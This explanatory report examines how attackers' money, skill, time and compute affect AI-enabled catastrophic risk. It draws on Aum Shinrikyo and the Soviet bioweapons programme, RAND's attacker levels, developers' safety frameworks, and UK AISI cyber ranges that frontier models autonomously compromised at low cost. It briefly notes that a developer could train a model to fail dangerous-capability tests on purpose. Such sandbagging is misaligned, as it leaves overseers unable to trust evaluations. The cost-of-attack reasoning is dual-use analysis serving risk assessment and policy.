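Much of the skill needed for biological weapons is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and can't easily pass on in writing. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes several forms of it. Some could be written down, but nobody has done so. Some is manual skill, which an apprentice learns from a master through trial and error. Some exists only in a team whose members have different training and have learned to work together. Money can buy equipment and manuals much faster than it can buy any of this knowledge.

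Aum's head of biological work had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the think tank CNAS, drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the project, said at its launch, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek thinks that if the cult had avoided its first mistakes in the biological programme, later ones would probably have stopped it.

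The cult was also badly run. Asahara seems to have set its direction on whims, and the leaders had short attention spans. They looked into plasma guns, earthquake machines and space mirrors several miles wide.

The need for secrecy also set the cult back. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests to mean a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police didn't know existed.

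Aum had less trouble with loyalty, because members of its inner circle had committed crimes together, which made it hard for any of them to leave. Its main weakness was that its people were bad at the work. The formula for conspiracies, (1 − r)ⁿ, leaves this out because it covers only the risk that somebody exposes or blocks the plan.

For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and found related problems in much richer programmes. She argues that a programme's success depends on how well its people create and share knowledge, and that secrecy hinders this by dividing staff into groups that aren't allowed to talk to each other. The Soviet programme hid behind civilian institutes, and many of its scientists knew only their own part of the work. By her account, when the programme moved production of an established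 weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, written instructions were not enough. Experienced staff had to move too, and the plant needed years to get the process working.

No reliable budget for the Soviet programme is available. But if the lower estimate of 30,000 staff is right and each cost only $5,000 a year, 19 years of work would have cost nearly $3 billion. The programme eventually produced working weapons, so enough people with enough time can overcome the barrier of tacit knowledge. An actor starting from nothing may find experienced staff and years of work harder to get than the money.

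### Reasons to distrust the record

A pessimist can accept all these figures and still doubt that they show much, because an actor may kill far fewer people with a weapon than it could kill. At least 66 people died in 1979 when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet programme's weapons were never used to kill on purpose, because the government had built them for a war that didn't come. The programme's low death toll in the table is therefore no evidence that billions of dollars can't buy the ability to kill on a mass scale.

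The choice of cases matters too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, and the two bombs dropped on Japan killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide and their followers killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, mostly with cheap weapons. The organisers controlled a state, which Aum could not have bought with any amount of money. With these two cases added, governments are responsible for the largest death tolls, but the link between spending and deaths is no clearer.

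Bleek knows of only two non-state attempts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's programme and the anthrax letters of 2001. He warns against generalising from a group as odd as Aum, and he thinks much of its failure came from bungling that a future group might avoid.

Few terrorists have tried to kill as many people as possible. Some of Oftedal's plotters wanted to murder one cartoonist or one member of parliament. Jefferson and colleagues list the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks as one of five "myths", their term for assumptions that are misleading but not necessarily false. If they are right, there will be few attempts. But we can't judge how a determined group would do from the failures of people who never aimed at mass death.

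Technology has also become cheaper, and some researchers expect it to remove the need for tacit knowledge. Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye wrote in 2009 that removing this need was a main aim of synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer. Jefferson and colleagues reply that standard parts don't turn everyone into an expert, just as standard aircraft parts don't let the general public build a plane. They point to iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, where teams get a lot of guidance from senior staff and still repeat failed experiments many times. One student who had hoped to gain some laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks because there was too little time to learn the basics.

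That evidence predates today's AI models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI published in August 2025. The test asked AI models about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Such a test can only cover knowledge that someone has managed to put into words, so it measures knowledge of unwritten laboratory tips better than manual skill or teamwork.

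The record also leaves out what stayed secret. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge illegal programme for almost two decades. Western governments learned its size only after scientists began to defect in 1989. Aum's biological attacks went unnoticed for years, and other groups may have failed unnoticed too. Hidden state programmes would mean that more actors have had dangerous weapons than we know, but hidden failures by small groups would make success even rarer than it looks.

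### What the absence of a catastrophe can show

No single actor has yet caused civilisation-scale destruction. Statisticians have a simple way to judge how reassuring such a record is, known as the rule of three. Suppose there have been n independent trials, each with the same chance p of disaster. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

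(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than one in 20. The solution is an upper bound, so the true value of p could be anywhere below it, including zero.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial.

| One trial | n | Upper 95% bound on the chance of civilisation-scale destruction |
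|---|---|---|
| A year since 1945 | 81 | 3.6% a year |
| A jihadi plot in Western Europe, 1994–2013 | 123 | 2.4% per plot |
| An attempt to make and spread airborne biological weapons, outside governments | 2 | 78% per attempt |

(With only two trials the shortcut 3/n gives an impossible 150%, so the last row uses the exact equation.)

The absence of any civilisation-scale attack in 81 years is strong evidence against a rate of one per decade, since at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about one in 5,000. But the record is still consistent with an annual risk as high as 3.6%, which would make the chance of at least one such attack in a century more than 97%. The upper limit for jihadi plots is lower but almost irrelevant, because none of those plots aimed at destruction on that scale. Aum may be the only good trial of a rich group that wants as many deaths as possible, and after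 a single failure, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 95%. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, about 3,000 serious attempts would have to fail without any succeeding.

Real attempts also break the rule's assumptions. Attackers copy each other, so their failures aren't independent, and a method that works may spread quickly. The largest event so far is also a poor guide to the largest possible one. Before September 11, the deadliest terrorist attacks had killed a few hundred people, and September 11 killed several times as many. We would also expect to find no civilisation-ending attack in the record even if the danger had always been high, because such an attack would have left few people to study the record.

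The assumption that p stays the same is probably the weakest, because the chance of success changes with the tools. If AI makes a competent attack much cheaper, we can learn little about the new chance of success from earlier attempts. We would need data on serious attempts that used the new tools, and the public record contains hardly any.

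## How much money do AI developers and security analysts assume an attacker has?

Because real attacks with the latest AI tools are rare, developers estimate the danger by testing their models. They give a model technical questions, have experts try to misuse it, or compare people who can use it with people who can't. Each test has to assume how much skill, time and money an attacker has, and its result holds only for attackers with similar resources.

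Zhang illustrates this with two invented attackers. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for several months, with less than $1,000 and the use of a university laboratory. The other is a criminal gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, rented computers and at most a week. The graduate already knows the science, so quizzing a model on biology would show little about how much it could help, while testing its planning would show more. The gang knows little about its targets and would gain most from the facts, a difference a tester would miss by calling both attackers "moderately capable".

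Two companies can also seem to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. One finding of "low risk" may mean that a beginner would not succeed within a week, and another that a funded team of experts would not succeed within a year. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the people standing in for attackers in a test fail, a better-funded team might still succeed.

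### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to prevent theft of advanced models' weights, ranks attackers on a five-level scale. Each level, called an operational capacity, describes a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
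| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have less money but more access |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state |
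| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the scale, with the same definitions, to the theft of AI companies' research secrets.

The budgets leave out what the state has already spent, which accounts for much of the danger at the higher levels. At the fourth level, $10 million for 100 people over a year comes to $100,000 each, which would cover little more than their salaries. RAND notes that analysts often judge an attack by its full price, such as $500,000 to buy or develop one way into a web browser, but a state that has already developed such tools can reuse them for much less. Earlier spending also explains why the president's launch order costs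 so little. A newcomer with $10 million would therefore be much weaker than an intelligence agency that spends $10 million on one operation.

RAND drew up the levels in consultation with experts and interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The experts rated how feasible 38 attack methods were for each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed much more about the three lower levels than about the two higher ones. Some of the most advanced methods are secret, and several interviewees said the public never learns of most attacks by well-resourced states.

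Those scores are for a single operation, but the top cyber powers can run more than 100 fourth-level operations a year. If each had an independent 3% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 100 succeeded. The budget for one operation can therefore understate what an attacker can do in a year.

### Zhang's six attributes

On a single scale, money, skill and staff all rise together. Real attackers are more uneven. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members but too little practical skill, and an insider may have access and hardly any money. Zhang therefore grades six attributes separately:

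- skill with AI models, from basic prompting to advancing the field
- knowledge of the relevant science or of hacking, from none to mastery
- organisation, from one to four people up to an institution with 100 or more members
- infrastructure, from what anyone can get to large permanent facilities
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from less than a day to more than six months

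Infrastructure has four grades and the other attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 different profiles. Nobody could test a model against them all, but a developer could state which ones it had tested against. Zhang's scheme is a proposal from a master's project submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, not an established standard.

The financial grades are as follows, with examples of what each sum can buy.

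| Tier | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | A subscription to a leading AI model |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Space in a shared commercial laboratory |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | A small cluster of AI chips for modifying an open-weight model |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | Modifying an open-weight model on a large scale |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Training a leading AI model from scratch |

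Zhang converted what attackers have spent to 2026 dollars and looked for clusters, then compared the boundaries between them with current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. Most of the data comes from Oftedal's 40 European plots, nearly all of which fall into the two lowest tiers. The September 11 attacks are in the "moderate" tier and Aum's chemical weapons are in the "substantial" tier.

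Zhang set the tiers for time in a similar way, using 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates and a security company's records of how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed (the median was 14 days). Zhang treats both as rough proxies because the terrorism data covers preparation and the network data covers the attack itself.

Zhang is most cautious about the top financial tier, calling it a preliminary attempt, because expensive operations are rare and outsiders struggle to work out who paid for what. At every tier, past spending shows only what attackers managed to raise or chose to spend, which may be more or less than they needed. Nearly all of them also worked without modern AI, so future spending may cluster around different amounts.

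### Attackers in the companies' frameworks

Zhang also checked how twelve developers' frontier safety frameworks described attackers as of April 21, 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe any attacker. The table gives seven of the other descriptions. The Google DeepMind entry is updated where the framework's newer version is known to keep the wording.

| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacker | Cyber attacker | Sum of money |
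|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | Someone with, for example, undergraduate-level knowledge | None |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Low- to medium-resourced actors | "well-resourced state actors" (September 2025 version) | None |
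| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months | $1 million of compute |
| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells with low or moderate skill to "a group with extensive resources" | None; the model competes with teams of human experts | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | From people with a scientific education to experts with doctorates | From low-skilled people to "a well-resourced and expert actor" | None |
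| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" | None |

Only Magic gave a sum of money. Its threshold is also the easiest to test, because a company could hire a few students and give them $1 million of compute and three months to attack a copy of a real system. But Magic did not define a "substantial chance" or say how much damage counts as breaking critical infrastructure. The $1 million covers only compute, and Magic did not specify what equipment or helpers the student has. As computing gets cheaper, $1 million buys a stronger attack each year.

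Much like the others, Meta recognises that money matters but doesn't quantify it. It aims to take "into account monetary costs", together with access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories. One of its cyber thresholds concerns a model that finds flaws for significantly less money or time than a team of human experts, who would need a month or more. The cost is relative, so if the team would cost $100,000, a model that did the work for $50,000 might count, and so might one that did it for $50. The $50 model would put the same attack within reach of far more people.

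Google DeepMind added a second, lower set of thresholds in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, notes that both levels for weapons of mass destruction concern low- to medium-resourced actors, but the harm is "significant" at one level and "severe" at the other. In the previous version of the framework, the company judged that these actors were unlikely to be as good at stealing model weights as groups at RAND's third level, which have up to $1 million. This hints at what the company meant by "medium", but the comparison was about ability to steal, so it sets no firm limit on the actors' budgets.

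Anthropic has changed how it describes richer attackers. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its own history of the policy. By April 2026 it was writing about expert-backed teams, which need not work for a state. METR's *Published company policies* lists three more versions since then, and the latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

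OpenAI sometimes defines a threshold without describing an attacker. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached this level.

This is partly reasonable, because if a model needs no human help, the skill of the person who gives the order hardly matters. But the cost of the attack still matters, because it limits how many people could run it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the company may still add such details.

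The largest omission is by major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, which Zhang found had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about. These developers have to consider every likely attacker before release because they can't take the weights back afterwards, whereas a company that sells access to its model can close an account when it discovers a dangerous use.

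### One model, two budgets

An invented example shows how much the assumed budget can change a verdict. Suppose that each try at some harmful task with a given model costs $2,000, including computing and staff time, and that one try in 1,000 succeeds. For an attacker who can afford k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999ᵏ

An attacker with $10,000 can afford five tries and has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, while one with $10 million can afford 5,000 tries and has a 99.3% chance. The developer could truthfully report that the first attacker is very unlikely to succeed and that the second is almost certain to.

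Testers face a similar choice when they decide how many times a model may try a task. Zhang asks whether five tries or 100 would better match an attacker's time and money. In the example, 100 tries would cost $200,000 and succeed 9.5% of the time. A company that stopped at five could easily see no successes and conclude that the model lacked the ability. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

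The example is too simple in several ways, and most of them matter more to the rich attacker. If there is a 70% chance that the model can't manage some necessary step however often it tries, the rich attacker's chance of success can't exceed 30%. If instead each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting the police, discovery is as likely to come first as success, and the rich attacker's chance falls to about 50%. If the task needs $1 million of equipment before the first try, the attacker with $10,000 has no chance, while the rich one can still afford 4,500 tries. Success rates on real cyber tests do rise with spending, but researchers have to measure how fast and for how long.

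### Little detail at the top

The scales are more detailed for small budgets than for large ones. Zhang's top tier starts at $10 million and has no upper limit. It includes Aum's chemical weapons programme, which Zhang puts at about $69 million in today's money, and would also include the American nuclear arsenal, which cost roughly $11 trillion, about 160,000 times as much. The three tiers between $1,000 and $10 million together cover only a 10,000-fold range.

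The other attributes have the same limit. Organisation reaches its top grade at 100 members with good record-keeping, and time reaches it at six months. A company with $10 million, 100 staff, good record-keeping and six months gets the same grades for money, organisation and time as a nuclear-armed state that has worked on a weapon for decades.

RAND's scale goes further, but it stops at $1 billion. The Manhattan Project cost more than that, and the Soviet biological weapons programme probably did too. RAND had no reason to include such projects, since it was studying theft, and $1 billion is a great deal to spend to steal one set of files. But the scale therefore leaves out some of the most important historical cases for thinking about the destruction of civilisation.

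The companies' terms are even less precise at this level. "Well-resourced" could mean having $5 million or $500 billion. Anthropic has written of the "strongest and most plausible threat actors" not bound by credible governance, which might mean terrorist groups, criminal organisations or governments.

Historically, states have caused the largest death tolls and built the most powerful weapons. A developer that tests for novices and small groups has therefore learned little about the actors most clearly able to pay for civilisation-scale destruction. But a pathogen that spreads by itself might need a much smaller budget than an arsenal, and if so, novices and small groups would be the right actors to study.

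According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible with existing methods. This doesn't mean that the model gave such programmes much help. A state already has scientists and laboratories, so a test would have to measure what the model adds to them, and a company can't easily find a weapons programme to use for comparison.

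### Why developers concentrate on smaller attackers

One reason to start with low-budget attackers is that far more people can raise $10,000 than $10 million, so even a small chance of success per attempt could lead to more successful attacks. Small attackers also have more to gain from AI, because a novice may have no other source of expert advice, while a state can hire virologists and hackers. Google DeepMind likewise expects its models to give low- to medium-resourced actors the most help with weapons of mass destruction.

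Developers can also do more about small attackers. A refusal or a closed account may be enough to stop a person with $1,000. A government can train its own model, steal a developer's model weights or do without AI, so the best response may be stronger security, diplomacy or deterrence. Governments also usually have something to lose, which is why Herman Kahn thought an expensive doomsday machine would probably not be built.

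These arguments are strong for attacks that kill dozens or thousands of people, the harms that the American state laws and most company frameworks address. They are weaker for the collapse of civilisation, because a single success would be enough and some of the few possible attackers have billions of dollars. The number of highly capable attackers may also grow. If AI can do the work of skilled staff, a rich individual or a company might buy what only a state could once organise.

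Developers can learn something about an attacker with $100 million without spending that much on a test. Microsoft's framework already calls for testers to extrapolate from the resources they used to those an attacker would have. A company could test a model with budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, publish the results and state how far it thinks the trend continues. An estimate for $100 million would still assume a budget a thousand times larger than the largest one tested, and a trend can end long before that.

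## What can an attacker buy with more compute?

An attacker can buy compute either to run an existing model or to train a new one. In published tests, one attempt at a simulated cyberattack with an existing model cost from about $1 to a few hundred dollars. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so few attackers could afford it.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

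The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published detailed evidence on what an attacker gets from running a model for longer. It tests AI models on narrow cyber tasks, which each involve finding and exploiting a weakness in one system, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos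 Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which no earlier model had completed.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route to success, and its security is stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

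| Model | Range | Complete successes | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not published |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not published |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not applicable |
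| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Mathur notes that an unrelated fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. That is a small sample, but if the model's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding every time.

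GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 a run, an attacker at the lowest of RAND's five levels, with a budget of up to $1,000, could pay for up to five attempts, and one with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000.

Real attackers would face obstacles that the test left out. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. It had also turned off one of Windows's built-in protections, which didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The models only had to take administrative control of its research section. A configuration error let them start with more internal access than AISI had intended, so the results are weak evidence of how often they could break in from outside.

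Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

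Other testers have found a similar jump, though less complete success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* described the AI systems of the time as "far from reliable end-to-end attackers", with results that varied a lot from run to run. Six months later, that unreliability had disappeared, at least on Zero Energy.

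### Do the returns flatten?

On AISI's narrow tasks, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

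success rate = 5% + 5.4% × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

On the same line, a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens, 13 times as many as a 30% rate. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At $10 per 50 million tokens, the larger attempt would cost about $130. The returns diminish quickly, but attempts are so cheap that an ordinary criminal could still afford to double the token budget many more times.

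The line must flatten eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100% and some steps may be beyond a model however long it runs. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As attempts get longer, this cost falls at first, because very short attempts rarely succeed, then rises once most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. A careful attacker would stop each attempt near the length where the cost per success is lowest and start a new one.

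McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether performance on seven benchmarks levelled off as models used more tokens. They counted a model as still improving if, at the end of its token budget, it was gaining at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

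Results outside hacking were mixed. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the score, and extra tokens hardly helped on medical questions. Feedback seems to explain part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only nine when they didn't. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether a step worked, while a laboratory experiment may take weeks to give a result, so the cyber results are a poor guide to what the same money would buy in biology.

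### Compute as labour

Compute increasingly works like hired labour, in that longer jobs need more of it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long tasks take skilled humans with the fewest tokens any AI agent needed to solve them. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the number of tokens needed grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A job that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

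AISI also gives a rule of thumb that work taking a human a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour's work needs millions and a week's work needs billions. These figures are only rough, because they climb faster than AISI's own formula implies. But a limit on tokens rules out the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrow tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours of human work to about 14.

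MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, is a harmless example of how much work money can already buy. Models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks. A billion tokens would cost about $2,300 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

An attacker can also run a thousand copies of a model at once and stop paying when the work is done. The extra copies help most when each can attack a different target, and less in a single long attack where each step depends on the one before.

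How much an attacker saves overall depends on how much of the work compute can't do. If software work makes up 90% of a project's cost and AI makes it almost free, the project becomes about ten times cheaper. If software work makes up only 30%, the cost falls by less than a third, because the attacker still has to pay for materials, buildings and people. Destroying civilisation would probably be more like the second case, because the plausible routes to it involve physical things such as weapons, pathogens or damaged power stations.

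### Past campaigns on cheap hardware

Many smaller harms need very little compute. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated what it would take to repeat four kinds of past campaign with models of up to 30 billion parameters (weights). He broke each campaign into pieces of text, images or speech, and used records of the real events to set the pieces' number and timing.

| Campaign | Work for the AI models | Time allowed |
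|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti in 2015, which lost over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 messages | 15–30 days |
| A network of automated accounts posting about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Fake nude images used for extortion | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | One spoken reply at a time | 1–2 seconds per reply |

Puri measured the processing and memory needed to produce each piece on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. He multiplied by the number of pieces, divided by the time allowed and repeated the calculation with many random combinations of assumptions. To cover anything he had missed, he multiplied the top of each range by ten and divided the bottom by ten. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimates for all four campaigns, and such a system costs a few thousand dollars second-hand.

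Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that models this small could run the campaigns well. For the email fraud, he also assumed that the attacker already controlled the company's email accounts, and gaining that control may have been the hard part of the fraud. Producing as many posts as the Brexit network also doesn't mean changing as many votes. His figures are therefore best read as the cost of producing the content, not of causing harm with it. They show that a lack of compute is unlikely to stop a fraudster, but they are not evidence about attacks that kill large numbers of people.

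Governments can't easily lower their compute limits far enough to catch such campaigns, because limits that low would also stop ordinary science and business. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the Brexit posts would take between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, and training one system to choose advertisements took 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. Puri's numbers don't quite support his claim that five ordinary uses of AI each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, because he gives only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations for a day of transcription at a small call centre.

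### Limits on training

Legal thresholds are mostly based on the number of operations used to train a model, and they are far higher than anything in Puri's study. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York use 10²⁶. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed much stricter limits. Its draft treaty of November 2025, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³.

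The cost of such a run can be roughly estimated from chip rental prices. Suppose that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million.

| Training compute | Who uses the limit | What happens above it | Chip rental for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | A ban | About $1.4 million |
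| 10²⁵ | European Union | Duties to assess and reduce risks | About $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents | About $140 million |

The rental leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so the real costs would be higher.

Regulators like to base thresholds on training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can partly check it from the number of chips, and the most capable models have usually needed the most. A high threshold also leaves out small companies and universities. The EU uses its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations to identify models that need a closer look. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can select a model for scrutiny even if it falls below.

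The main objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Every model in Puri's study falls below the EU's limit. He found that the model size needed for a given score on a set of standard tests fell about tenfold in a year, although some developers may have tuned their models to those tests. Training compute also doesn't reflect how long the user runs the model. The jump from two-hour to 14-hour tasks in AISI's results came entirely from larger token budgets. Puri prefers testing directly for dangerous abilities, but he notes that these tests quickly become outdated and that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail them on purpose.

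Puri does accept one argument for controlling compute, that it can limit harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or drone swarms. Such controls would do less to stop an attacker who needs only one dangerous design.

MIRI's limit is lower because it is meant to prevent the creation of an AI far more capable than humans, not to collect reports about large models. MIRI set it below the compute of today's leading models to leave a margin of safety. The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

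Better training methods would shrink that margin, so the treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Critics can fairly object that this would restrict a lot of ordinary computer science and be hard to enforce. The treaty also needs the United States and China to agree, and its drafters admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. A ban on new training wouldn't affect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

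### How fast does the price fall?

If the training compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, and the price falls with it, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million after

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

years. Estimates of r vary widely.

| Yearly fall | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | The data end in 2023; the plausible range is 1.8 to 5.3 |
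| 6-fold | 2.6 | Epoch AI (2025) | Developers rarely publish their training compute |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | Scher (2025) | A quick analysis; this is the low end of a range that reaches 60 |

The slowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Across that interval, the wait ranges from 2.8 to 7.8 years. Epoch AI later put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a rate of about sixfold.

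Scher, who also worked on MIRI's treaty, looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 and at the least compute anyone had used to match an earlier result. He warned that his analysis might contain major mistakes. His higher figure is still plausible, because it includes improvements made after a model's main training and because developers who are catching up can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's output.

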